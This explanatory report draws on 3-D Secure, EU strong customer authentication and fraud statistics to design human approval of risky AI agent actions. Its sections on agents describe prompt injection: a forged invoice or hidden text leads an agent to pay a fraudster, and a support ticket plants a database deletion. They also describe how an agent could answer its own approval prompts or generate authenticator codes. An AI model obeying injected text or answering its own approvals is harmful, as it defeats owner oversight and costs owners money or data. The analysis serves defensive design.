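# Step-up verification in payments and the approval of high-stakes actions by AI agents

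## What is step-up verification, and why would an AI agent need it?

Step-up verification means asking for additional proof only when a transaction or action looks risky. Most people who shop online have encountered it. Many purchases go through after a light check that the customer never sees, but occasionally the bank pauses one and asks the customer to confirm it, often in an app on their phone.

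Developers of AI agents have arrived at a similar arrangement. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by reading email, ordering payments or changing a company's computer systems. Letting it work unsupervised is dangerous, and asking its owner about every step defeats the purpose of having it. So the agent handles routine tasks alone, and a person approves the actions that could do real damage. Card networks have worked on much the same trade-off since 2001, so their practice is an obvious place to look for guidance.

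### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what they may do. A junior bank clerk, for example, can authenticate successfully but have no authority to approve a mortgage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes guidelines on digital identity, defines authentication in its *Glossary* as a process in which someone proves "possession and control" of one or more of an account's authenticators, such as a password or a security key. The same glossary defines authorising as deciding to grant access, which software typically does by evaluating attributes of whoever is asking.

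Authentication shows only that somebody controls the authenticators. From that, we infer that this person is the account holder, and then that the account holder wants what was requested.

A factor is a kind of proof of identity, and there are three: something a person knows (a password, a PIN), something a person has (a phone, a card) and something a person is (a fingerprint, a face). NIST also counts behaviour, such as typing rhythm or the angle at which someone holds a phone, among biometric characteristics. Two passwords are only one kind of factor. Combining different kinds improves security because thieves usually get hold of them in different ways. For example, a thief on another continent can use a fake login page to collect a password, but not the phone. The combination helps only as long as the factors are independent, meaning that breaking one doesn't help an attacker break the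 other.

NIST has a separate term, authentication intent, for confirming that a person means to authenticate, for instance by requiring them to press a button. This defends against malicious software on the person's device that would otherwise authenticate an attacker without the person's knowledge. A button press is evidence that a person was there and acted, but it doesn't show whether they understood the payment they were approving.

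The last part of step-up verification is a separate channel to the approver, which the party making the request cannot read from or write to. Payment documents usually call this channel "out-of-band". A thief who types a stolen card number into a shop's website controls that browser window but not the cardholder's phone. If the bank sends its question to the phone, the cardholder sees it and the thief cannot answer it.

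### One card payment under 3-D Secure

3-D Secure is the protocol that puts these pieces together for online card payments. Visa developed the first version in 2001. EMVCo, a standards body that six card networks own (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa), looks after the current one. EMVCo's *EMV 3DS for E-Commerce* (2022) and an infographic from Visa describe what happens when a customer buys, say, a 200 euro coat:

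1. The customer enters card details on the merchant's checkout page.
2. The merchant's 3-D Secure provider sends the card issuer, which is the customer's bank, data about the transaction, the payment method and the device.
3. The issuer works out how risky the transaction looks. It may accept the customer as genuine without asking anything, or it may prompt the customer for more proof.
4. The issuer sends the result to the merchant.
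5. The merchant submits the payment for authorisation, with a flag that records the result of the authentication.

The issuer doesn't decide whether to pay until the fifth step, so it can refuse a payment even after the customer passes authentication, for example because the account is empty.

Step three matters most here. *Optimising Online Payment Authentication with EMV 3-D Secure*, by Tabitha Odom, who chairs the EMVCo working group on the protocol, gives the two paths their official names. In the Frictionless Flow, the issuer accepts the transaction after a real-time risk assessment, and the customer notices nothing. In the Challenge Flow, the customer must give the issuer something more, such as a one-time passcode or an approval in the banking app. The specification defines over a hundred data elements for the exchange between merchant and issuer, so the issuer can have a lot of information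 before it asks the customer for anything.

Suppose the coat does trigger a challenge, and the customer is shopping in a browser. Odom describes the sequence in *EMV 3-D Secure*. The merchant opens a frame inside its checkout page, where the issuer displays an instruction to switch to the banking app. The customer approves the payment there, returns to the shop's page and presses "Complete". EMVCo recommends a variant in which the issuer picks up the result itself and passes it to the merchant, because customers miss that last button and the transaction times out. The app may run on the same device as the browser or on a different one. Some merchants and issuers report lower success rates when the purchase starts in a phone's browser, and Odom names the use of an app on that same phone as a primary cause. Using one phone also makes the approval less separate from the purchase, since whoever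 has taken over the phone may be able to reach both the browser and the app.

According to documentation from the payment-technology company Verifone, the issuer challenged the cardholder under 3D Secure 1.0.2, and the successor protocol added the silent path, which lets the issuer skip the challenge after a risk analysis. The phrase "step-up authentication" is at least as old as that change. Finextra's *EMVCo publishes 3D Secure 2.0 specification* uses it for one-time passcodes and biometric checks over a separate channel.

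The payments industry asks customers for less verification, despite its fraud problem, because rejecting genuine purchases also costs money. A false decline is a genuine purchase rejected as suspected fraud. EMVCo quotes an estimate that losses from false declines would reach $443 billion worldwide by the start of 2021, nearly 70 times the losses from fraud. EMVCo has a standard to promote, and the estimate may well be too high, but even a tenth of that figure would exceed the losses from fraud.

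Two other features of the protocol matter for agents. The first is that liability for fraudulent transactions shifts away from merchants, which EMVCo lists as a benefit to them. It usually shifts to the issuer, so the party that scores the risk tends to have its own money at stake. The second, which Odom calls Decoupled Authentication, lets customers who are not at the checkout approve a payment separately from the payment flow. A merchant can start it for a telephone order or a subscription payment. An agent that shops while its owner is asleep would need something similar.

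### What European law requires

European Union law requires the stronger check. Article 97 of the second Payment Services Directive (2015) obliges payment providers to apply strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer accesses their payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else through a remote channel that may carry a risk of fraud or other abuse. SCA uses at least two independent factors of different kinds. For remote payments, the provider must also tie the authentication to a specific amount and payee, a rule known as dynamic linking.

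The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) exempts some payments from SCA according to their risk, amount, recurrence and channel. For example, a provider may skip SCA if real-time analysis finds no abnormal spending or behaviour and the payment meets certain other conditions. If the provider cannot rate the payment as low-risk, it has to go back to SCA. The regulation therefore requires verification unless the provider has a recognised reason to skip it, whereas 3-D Secure lets the issuer skip verification unless it sees a reason to ask for it. Anyone who designs an approval step for an agent has to pick one of these defaults, and the choice matters most for actions that nobody anticipated.

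SCA became applicable on 14 September 2019, although much of online retail was not ready. A month later, the European Banking Authority set a deadline of 31 December 2020 for online card payments (*EBA publishes Opinion on the deadline and process for completing the migration*, 2019). The EU is now replacing the underlying legislation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to the payments practitioner Berryman in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Parliament had yet to vote on that text, and none of it was law on 2 November. The basic duty seems unlikely to change much, as the lawyers Zammit and Savona report that the compromise text keeps the core requirement for multi-factor authentication and makes the exemptions clearer.

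### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program and gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured instruction with exact arguments, the program runs it. A call to a payment tool might contain an account number, an amount, a currency and a reference. The program then adds the result to the model's input, the model produces its next output, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. A long task can involve hundreds of calls.

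The model produces a tool call, and the surrounding program runs it to move the money, usually with credentials that the owner has supplied. This leaves a natural place for a check between the two steps, when the action is fully specified but has not happened yet. An approval step holds the call there and presents a person with an approval card, a screen that shows the proposed action.

Step-up verification is useful even when an agent works for its owner, partly because the agent can make mistakes. It can misread an instruction, confuse two similar names or take a drastic shortcut to a reasonable goal. Human assistants do this too, but an agent can act on a mistake within seconds and then take twenty more steps that depend on it.

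The other reason is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. This is possible because the owner's request, the web page the agent has just opened and the email it is summarising all reach the model as text. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to give the owner's words priority, but this training only creates a tendency, which the surrounding software doesn't enforce as it would a file permission. An outsider can therefore sometimes get the agent to work for them by wording a document in the right way.

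An attacker who manipulates an agent doesn't need to steal a password. The agent logs in as usual, with valid credentials, from the usual machine, and requests something its owner never wanted. Cross-site request forgery is an older web security problem of the same kind. In NIST's example, a person has their bank open in one browser window, clicks a malicious link in an email and unintentionally authorises a large transfer. That attack exploits a flaw in a particular site, which the site's developers can fix. An agent is exposed to the equivalent whenever it reads something a stranger wrote, and such reading is a large part of what people want agents to do.

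### An invoice and a database

Suppose a small company's agent can read its inbox and order transfers from its bank account. The owner asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros. The agent finds the invoice in an email, extracts the amount and account number, and prepares the payment. The invoice may be genuine, or it may contain a fraudster's account number under the supplier's letterhead, or hidden text addressed to the agent. The payment would probably be a bank transfer, so 3-D Secure would not apply, but SCA would in principle. The European Commission states that the SCA requirements cover payers that are legal entities as well as individuals. It allows an exemption for dedicated corporate payment processes that the authorities find secure enough, but this is more likely to help a multinational than a firm using ordinary online banking.

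Now suppose an agent that manages a software company's cloud systems is about to delete a production database, the one its live service uses. The company may have moved its data elsewhere and want to stop paying for the old copy. But the agent may also have mistaken the live database for a test copy, or an outsider may have planted the request in a support ticket. The tool call could be identical in all three cases, and perhaps only one line long. Unlike a card payment, it has no amount or payee to check, and there is no card issuer with years of the customer's history to compare it with and a financial reason to judge it correctly. If the company has no backup, or the agent can delete the backups too, a refund won't restore the data.

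In both examples, a payments engineer would contact the owner on a separate channel and get strong proof of their identity. This remedy assumes that confirming identity also confirms consent. According to the opening recital of the Commission's regulation, authentication should ensure that the person using a payment service "is the legitimate user and therefore is giving consent" to the transfer. That inference is fairly safe when a person types in their own password to make their own payment, though fraudsters already exploit it by deceiving genuine customers. It is much less safe when software uses genuine credentials with its owner's permission to make a payment prompted by a line in somebody else's email. Which parts of the payment practice rest on facts about human customers that do not hold for agents?

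## Has step-up verification reduced payment fraud, and what gets past it?

Step-up verification appears to have made stolen card details much less useful to thieves in Europe. It has done little to stop payer manipulation, in which a fraudster deceives the genuine customer into making or approving a payment. Payer manipulation now accounts for most of the money that fraudsters take by bank transfer.

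### The European figures

The best evidence comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB). It combines half-yearly data from 2022 to 2024 on fraud cases, which EU law requires banks and other payment providers to report. The totals cover the EU, Norway and Iceland. Liechtenstein, the only other member of the European Economic Area (EEA), began reporting too late to be included. Providers classify their own cases, and some send incomplete or misclassified data, so the regulators keep revising old figures and warn against comparing one edition with another.

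Reported fraud came to 3.4 billion euros in 2022, 3.5 billion in 2023 and 4.2 billion in 2024, according to the EBA (2025). The fraud rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or 2 euros in every 100,000. That average hides large differences between payment methods, as these 2024 figures from the EBA and ECB show. (E-money is a prepaid electronic balance, such as the money in some payment apps.)

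| | Bank transfers | Cards | E-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | €2.5 billion | €1.3 billion | €0.1 billion |
| Fraud rate, by value | 0.001% | 0.033% | 0.018% |
| Share of electronic payments with SCA, by value | 77% | 64% | 70% |
| Fraud rate without SCA, compared with SCA | Lower | 2 times as high within the EEA, 3 times outside it | Higher |
| Share of losses that customers bore | about 85% | 38% | 26% |

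In 2024, there were about 17 million fraudulent card payments, averaging 76 euros each, and about 1.2 million fraudulent bank transfers, averaging 2,155 euros. The fraud rate for transfers is low mainly because companies use them to move very large sums, and individuals can still lose their savings.

### How much of the difference is due to SCA?

None of this evidence comes from a randomized experiment. Banks chose which payments to check with SCA, largely by how risky they looked, and riskier payments have higher fraud rates anyway.

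Comparing the fraud rates of authenticated and unauthenticated transfers can be misleading, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a bank handles 10,000 high-risk transfers, of which 20 would be fraudulent without any check, and 10,000 low-risk ones, of which 2 are fraudulent. It applies SCA only to the high-risk transfers and stops half of the fraud there. That leaves 10 frauds among the authenticated transfers and 2 among the others, so the authenticated transfers have five times the fraud rate even though SCA halved their fraud.

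The EBA and ECB explain their result for bank transfers by noting that banks often skip SCA for transfers between a customer's own accounts and for payments through secure corporate systems, both of which give thieves little opportunity. This is plausible, but the regulators did not test it by comparing payments of similar risk. Authenticated transfers would also compare poorly if SCA did nothing against the most common kind of transfer fraud. This is probably part of the explanation, because a customer who is deceived into making a transfer still passes SCA.

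Banks skip SCA for card payments they consider low-risk and for many contactless payments in shops, where fraud is rare. (In 2024, the fraud rate for remote card payments was 13 times the rate for in-person ones.) Card payments without SCA should therefore have a lower fraud rate, but within the EEA their rate was twice that of card payments with SCA. This suggests that SCA may reduce the risk of fraud on a given card payment by more than half.

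Thieves also choose which payments to attack. If they give up on authenticated payments and attack the rest, the gap between the two groups widens even if total fraud stays the same. Something similar happened in Britain after its banks introduced chip cards in 2003. Fraud on payments made online, by phone or by post rose by 118% between 2003 and 2008. *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (Murdoch and Anderson, 2010) attributes the rise to the chip cards, which had made fraud in shops harder. Online shopping was also growing, so the cards are unlikely to be the only cause.

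The most striking number in the European data is also the easiest to misread. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where, as the EBA points out, SCA is not legally required and merchants and banks often do without it. The comparison is between fraud rates, and the baseline is domestic payments. It would be wrong to credit SCA with the whole difference, for two reasons:

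- Card payments to recipients outside the EEA had substantially higher fraud rates even when the customer did go through SCA.
- Crossing a border seems to add risk whatever the method of payment. Direct debits, in which the payee collects the money, do not appear in the regulators' SCA comparison at all. Their fraud rate was still more than 25 times higher across borders than at home, although this rests on relatively few cases.

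The EBA and ECB suspect that payment providers in different countries do not cooperate enough against criminals. According to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026), the central bank of Cyprus cites the same problem, along with differing national rules, to explain why card fraud there was about 24 times more likely in cross-border payments. The danger outside the EEA has not necessarily grown. The EBA put the multiple at 10 when it announced the previous edition, but the revisions and the warning about comparing editions make the change hard to interpret.

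Comparing fraud before and after SCA would be more informative, but it isn't possible with these data because complete reporting begins in 2022, after the end-of-2020 deadline for applying SCA to online card payments.

The figures do support the narrower conclusion that SCA very probably prevents a good deal of fraud by thieves who have a customer's card details but not their phone. Card payments with SCA consistently had lower fraud rates than those without it, both inside and outside the EEA, and by number as well as by value, as we would expect if SCA stops these thieves. Stolen card details accounted for more than half of remote card fraud by value in 2024. It is not known how much SCA has reduced fraud overall.

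### When the genuine customer makes the payment

The regulators also classify fraud by how the payment order came about. In more than 90% of card fraud by value, the fraudster gave the order. But in bank transfers, payer manipulation made up 65% of fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024, and its share by number rose from 55% to 71%.

Applying those shares to the totals suggests that payer manipulation by bank transfer grew by roughly half a billion euros in one year, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. Total payment fraud grew by 602 million euros over the same period, so payer manipulation accounts for most of the increase.

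In a typical case, someone phones a customer and claims to work for the bank's fraud department. The caller says the customer's savings are in danger and must go to a "safe" account at once. The customer opens the real banking app on their own phone, enters the account number and the amount, and confirms with a fingerprint. Other fraudsters pose as relatives, police officers or investment advisers. Many use social networks to find victims, learn about them and build trust over time.

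SCA works as intended in the phone call example. The bank correctly confirms that the account holder has the phone and that the fingerprint matches. Dynamic linking ties the approval to the amount and payee that the customer entered. Even a perfect identity check would not help, because the customer is the account holder. The customer is mistaken about who owns the other account and why the money needs to go there, and SCA checks neither.

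SCA can still stop some frauds that rely on deception, such as when a fraudster collects a customer's password on a fake login page and then orders the payment himself, because someone other than the customer is trying to use the account. Whether the customer gave away a password or made the payment themselves also has a large effect on who gets their money back.

### Who bears the loss

Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The EBA attributes this mainly to scams that tricked customers into starting the payment. Current EU law gives customers a strong right to a refund for unauthorised payments, but banks generally regard a payment the customer made as authorised, even if the customer was deceived into making it.

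A recent Polish case shows how strong the right to a refund can be. A woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer and entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website. The fraudster used them to transfer about 700 euros. Her bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a press release on the judgment of 15 October, explains that a bank in this position must refund the customer by the end of the next business day. The only exception is when the bank reasonably suspects the customer of the fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities. After refunding, the bank can try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence. The woman would have been in a much weaker position if she had been tricked into sending the money herself.

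SCA may make customers' position worse. The EBA and ECB suggest that customers bear so much of the loss partly because banks may treat every payment that passed SCA as authorised, which turns proof that the customer was present into evidence against them. The regulators no longer accept this inference and note that authentication does not automatically amount to authorisation. National practice varies. Austrian providers bore about 40% of transfer losses in 2024, whereas customers bore more than 80% in most of the EEA.

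Arguments about who should pay for fraud go back to the early years of 3-D Secure. Murdoch and Anderson thought the protocol succeeded because it shifted liability from merchants to card issuers. By 2010 Visa's version alone had 250 million users, while better-designed login systems that offered businesses no such protection had failed to catch on. Issuers could then pass the liability on to customers through their terms and conditions. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms, for example, made customers "financially responsible for all uses" of its version of 3-D Secure.

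Customers got little security in return. They had to type a password into a frame inside the shop's page, and the frame had no address bar, so they couldn't easily tell who was asking for it. When one of the two researchers asked his bank about the address behind the frame, the bank told him it was a phishing site, but it belonged to the company that ran the checks for many British banks. Customers usually set up the password in the middle of a purchase, when their attention was on buying. Some banks let anyone who knew the cardholder's date of birth reset it.

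Murdoch and Anderson wanted the bank to show the customer the amount and the merchant, and to ask for a code approving that particular payment. In the longer term, they wanted banks to issue a cheap device with a display that customers could trust. They also argued that banks should be allowed to shift liability to customers only after giving them technology that really let them decide what to authorise. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, whose product the paper recommends as one of several stopgaps, but the paper's criticisms do not depend on that recommendation.

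Europe has since adopted the first of these ideas as dynamic linking, and a password alone no longer satisfies SCA. A provider that uses an exemption from SCA is also liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, which gives it a reason to use exemptions carefully. The trusted device has had less success, since many banks now send the approval to the customer's ordinary phone. Murdoch and Anderson also warned that a system is unlikely to be secure if one party guards it and another pays when it fails. That incentive problem remains for bank transfers, because banks design the checks while customers still pay for most of the failures.

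### Remedies outside authentication

Lawmakers have mostly stopped trying to prevent payer manipulation with better authentication, and the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation relies on other measures, some of which extend existing practice. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December 2026 and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so customers will not benefit from them before late 2028.

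**Checking the payee's name.** Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the payee's name, as the customer typed it, with the name of the account holder before sending a transfer in euros. The regulation would extend this check to all credit transfers and require a bank that got it wrong to refund the money. The check should be good at catching a forged invoice that carries a real supplier's name and a fraudster's account number. It will probably help less when a caller has already given the victim a reason to expect an unfamiliar name.

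**Delaying higher limits.** Customers would be able to set a maximum for each payment or period. If they raised it through an app or by phone, the new limit would take effect after four hours by default. The wait would give a victim time to calm down, call the bank or talk to a relative. Customers could shorten the delay or switch it off, but The Portugal Brief reports that this change would also be delayed. Otherwise a fraudster could talk the customer into switching it off first.

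**Monitoring transactions.** A bank can look for signs of fraud in a payment, such as an unusual amount or a new payee. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the regulation strengthens the duty to do this, including in real time for instant transfers, and links failures to do so to refunds. The payee's bank would also have to freeze transactions it found suspicious, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. That bank may know things the payer's bank doesn't, for instance that an account opened last week has just received money from thirty strangers.

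Fraud is harder to stop when payments are instant. Over the three years in the EBA and ECB data, the number of instant transfers in the countries with full figures rose by 98%, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. By value, however, fraud grew less than instant transfers overall, by 59% compared with 74%.

**Refunding victims.** If a fraudster posed as the customer's own bank, the bank would have to refund the full amount, provided the customer told the bank promptly and reported the fraud to the police. The bank would have 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and it could refuse only if it had objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. Someone who sent money to a fake relative, police officer or investment adviser would have no claim under this rule.

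Refund duties are the most contentious of these measures. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) objects that people often expect banks to compensate victims even when the fraud began outside the banks' control, and calls for clear responsibility across the whole digital economy. The objection is partly right, since a bank cannot take down a fraudulent advertisement or stop a caller from faking a phone number. The regulation would partly address this by requiring telephone and internet companies to act against impersonation on their networks. Online platforms that ignored a warning about fraudulent content would also be liable to the banks that had reimbursed the victims. But banks control the payment, which is the last point at which anyone can stop the money. A bank that has to refund its customers has much more reason to build a good warning or a sensible delay.

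It is too early to say how well these remedies work. The European data end in 2024, before the name check became mandatory. Irish figures for 2025 are discouraging, though the check was in force for less than three months of that year. Fraudulent payments rose by 27.2% to 179 million euros, and customers bore 84 million of the 112.7 million euros in losses, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

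When an AI agent prepares a payment, checking the approver's identity does not test whether the approver has been misled. The owner of the small company with the 4,800 euro invoice could confirm the payment with a fingerprint, on a phone that no attacker has touched, and still send the money to a fraudster because the agent took the account number from a forged email. The fraudster wouldn't need to speak to the owner, who would be relying on the agent's description of the payment. A stronger identity check would not help, but a payee-name check might, because it compares the payment with information that came from neither the email nor the agent.

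## How does an AI agent differ from a human account holder?

NIST wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for people. The guidelines use "person" to mean only a human being, and they don't explicitly cover machines that log in to other machines or software that uses an account on somebody's behalf. An AI agent does both. In February, NIST staff asked the public, among other things, what would count as strong authentication for an agent, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). They received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, but in November NIST had not yet settled the question.

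### The three factors, applied to an agent

Each kind of factor has a rough equivalent for agents:

| Factor | For a person | For an agent | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something known | A password | A key or token in a file | The requester has a copy | Who else has one |
| Something possessed | A phone or card | A key in a security chip | The request came through that machine | Which program on the machine made it |
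| Something the person is | A fingerprint or face | Attestation of the software | An approved program started on genuine hardware | How the program will respond to what it reads |

A person can keep a password in their head until they type it, but an agent's secret has to be stored where software can read it, usually in a configuration file or in the memory of the program that runs the agent. The secret is often an API key, a long string that a program sends with each request instead of a username and password. Anyone who copies the key can use it from another machine, and the owner may not notice because the original still works. A fraudster has to trick a human customer into typing a password, whereas malicious software on the agent's machine only has to open a file. A second secret adds very little protection, since whatever copied the first can probably copy it too.

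*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of about 5,200 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Most needed credentials, and about half relied on fixed keys or tokens. Fewer than one in ten used OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account. Fixed keys often leak. The security firm GitGuardian looks for credentials that developers have published by accident. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts about 1.3 million leaks tied to AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. Owners are also slow to cancel their keys. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

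A security chip prevents this kind of copying. It signs requests with the key but never releases the key, so a thief who takes every file on the machine still can't log in from elsewhere. NIST's highest authentication level requires a key that can't be exported. Such keys may be a secondary part of a person's identity, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats them as the main basis for trusting an agent.

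Even if malware on the same machine can't steal the key from the chip, it may still be able to use the key by asking the chip for a signature, and most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked, according to Ganesan. On a phone, authentication intent addresses this problem by requiring the person to press or touch something each time. Nobody is there to do that when an agent works overnight, and if the agent's own software could press the button, other software might be able to press it too. An agent therefore cannot operate a passkey, a cryptographic key that a person's device uses to sign a challenge after the person unlocks the device.

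The third factor has no direct equivalent, because an agent has no body to measure. Biometric checks work for people even though faces and fingerprints are not secret, because a sensor compares them with someone who is present. NIST accepts them only in combination with a physical device. An agent might instead be identified by its behaviour. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reject this idea because the same prompt can lead to different actions. They may be too quick to do so, since a person's typing rhythm also varies, and a profile of many requests might still be informative. But a developer can change that profile suddenly by updating the model. Another candidate is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These are stable, but every copy of the model has the same ones, so they cannot distinguish between agents that run on the same model.

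The nearest substitute is attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement about the software running on it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version for agents on Amazon's cloud, which works as follows:

1. A program loads into a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line.
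2. The program runs the agent behind a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content, and computes a second hash from the user's request and the agent's response.
3. The hardware signs both hashes with a key whose certificate leads back to the cloud provider.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the first hash with that of the published program, and recomputes the second.

The researchers tampered with the guardrail, the signed statement or the response in 210 trials, and verification detected every attempt. The protection made responses about a third slower.

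A valid attestation here proves that a particular program produced a given response to a given request, but not that the program works well. One of the filters in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. The attestation also didn't cover the language model, because the program accessed it through an outside company's service.

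The user also has to know what the approved program does. A company that keeps its agent's code secret can prove that some code ran correctly, but not that the code deserves trust, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. An auditor could inspect the code and publish its hash without revealing the code, but then the user has to trust the auditor.

Attestation is good at detecting substituted software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes an agent that presents valid credentials while running a compromised model, which attestation can expose if it covers the model. Attestation establishes that a system started with approved software, and even that depends on the hardware, its vendor and an up-to-date list of approved versions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Prompt injection arrives later as ordinary input and leaves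 the program unchanged, so an agent that has just read a malicious email still passes the same attestation. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether the agent's observed actions fit the job it is authorised to do. This is closer to a bank's transaction monitoring than to a fingerprint check, and it requires somebody to define the limits of the job.

### When the genuine agent makes the request

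In an account takeover, an outsider poses as the customer, and authentication works by requiring something the outsider lacks. After a prompt injection, the request comes from the owner's own agent, which has everything authentication could require. Otsuka and colleagues describe today's mechanisms as authenticating the container and not the content, because a service can confirm which agent is connected but not whether its next action is within its authority.

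Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* describes the typical case, in which an attacker with few privileges gets a more privileged component to make a request for them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" that developers may never be able to fix completely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC recommends reducing both the risk and the impact of prompt injection, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be suitable for a language model.

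The usual warning signs of fraud are also less useful for agents. NIST suggests that a login from an unexpected place or a cloud service's address might justify additional checks. A harmless agent running in a data centre could trigger such a check at every login, and it would look the same if it were hijacked.

Prompt injection is more like payer manipulation than account takeover, because the genuine party makes the request after being misled. When a fraudster deceives a bank's customer, the bank would ask that same customer for confirmation. An agent, however, has an owner, who may never have seen the malicious email that misled it and may recognise at once that the request is wrong. Asking the owner can therefore stop an attack that no check on the agent would detect, provided the question reaches the owner unaltered and the answer comes from the owner rather than the agent.

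### The agent's reach

Whether that is possible depends on the agent's reach, which is everything that the agent, or whoever has taken it over, can read, write or operate. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) include the agent's memory, its tools and their outputs, the machine it runs on, any credentials on that machine, and every channel it can use, including its chat with the owner. They argue that a check is independent of the agent only if it lies outside this reach, whatever type of factor it uses.

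Suppose the small company's invoice agent runs on the owner's laptop and can read the company's email. The bank wants additional proof before it sends the 4,800 euros:

- **A code by email** is within the agent's reach, because the agent reads the inbox.
- **A reply of "yes" in the agent's chat** is also within reach. The agent writes the question, and software that controls the chat may be able to supply the answer.
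- **A code from an authenticator app** would normally count as something the owner has. But if the secret that generates the codes is on the laptop, the agent can generate them as well.
- **An approval on the owner's phone** is outside the agent's reach, unless the agent can operate the phone or the laptop displays its messages.

The type of factor is a useful shorthand for human customers but a poor guide to what an agent can do, because one machine may hold the password, the code generator and the inbox. Judging by type can also mean rejecting a pair of factors even though an agent might not be able to use both. European law would not accept a key in the laptop and a key in the finance director's phone as two factors of different kinds, because both are possessions, but the agent could control the laptop's key without being able to use the phone's.

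Under the test proposed by Kodathala and colleagues, an approval is independent of the agent if an attacker who controls everything within the agent's reach has only a negligible chance of carrying out an action that the owner did not approve. The test is deliberately pessimistic. A malicious email seldom gives an attacker control of the whole machine, so a check can fail the test and still stop many real attacks. For example, a passkey on the agent's own machine fails, but how much it protects in practice depends on how the machine separates it from the agent. Pessimism seems reasonable for large payments and deletions, because it is hard to predict how much control a particular injection will give an attacker. Even when a check passes the test, an owner can still approve a harmful action that the approval card describes accurately.

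The actions open to an agent also change over time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that they depend on the tools its operator has registered as well as on the model. If the owner connects the agent to a messaging app, a code that the bank sends through that app is no longer independent of the agent. The bank cannot detect this, so whoever sets up the agent has to reconsider the approval step each time they add a tool.

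### Scale, delegation and damage

A person might make a few payments a day, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents become more common, and warns that people will start approving them by reflex. So an approval step that works for an occasional bank transfer cannot simply be applied to every tool call.

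A bank has good reason to worry if the same customer seems to be logged in from Lisbon and Tokyo at once, but an agent's operator may deliberately run thousands of copies with the same configuration. Otsuka and colleagues note that nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy of a key or model from another. The copies may also fail together, because one malicious document could mislead every copy that reads it, whereas a caller who impersonates a bank has to deceive customers one at a time.

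Companies often make it harder to tell agents apart. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. South writes that services often log an agent's actions the same way as its user's. After an incident, the company may not know which agent acted, or whether a person did.

Agents also hand work to other agents. The owner might instruct a bookkeeping agent, which asks another agent to read invoices and a third to order payments. Each step should narrow what the next agent may do, but Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along the way trace a request back to the person who started it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so software can't reliably check whether one step granted more than the last. A bank that receives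 an order from the payment agent might be familiar with the agent but not know what the owner asked for.

An agent's owner may not make clear what they want. A payment form has boxes for the amount and the payee, so submitting it is fairly good evidence of what the customer wanted. An agent's owner may forward a long email thread and write "please sort this out", and the agent has to work out what that permits. An agent's possible actions are also much more varied than payments. It might delete files, change who can read them, email customers or publish software, and these actions have no common measure, like the amount of a payment, that a service could use to compare their risks.

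Some of these actions also cause harm that a refund can't repair. A bank can return 4,800 euros, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer list that strangers have read. An agent has no legal standing, so someone else has to pay for the harm it causes. Payment systems have rules, however contentious, on who bears a loss, but as of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

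### Where agents are easier to check

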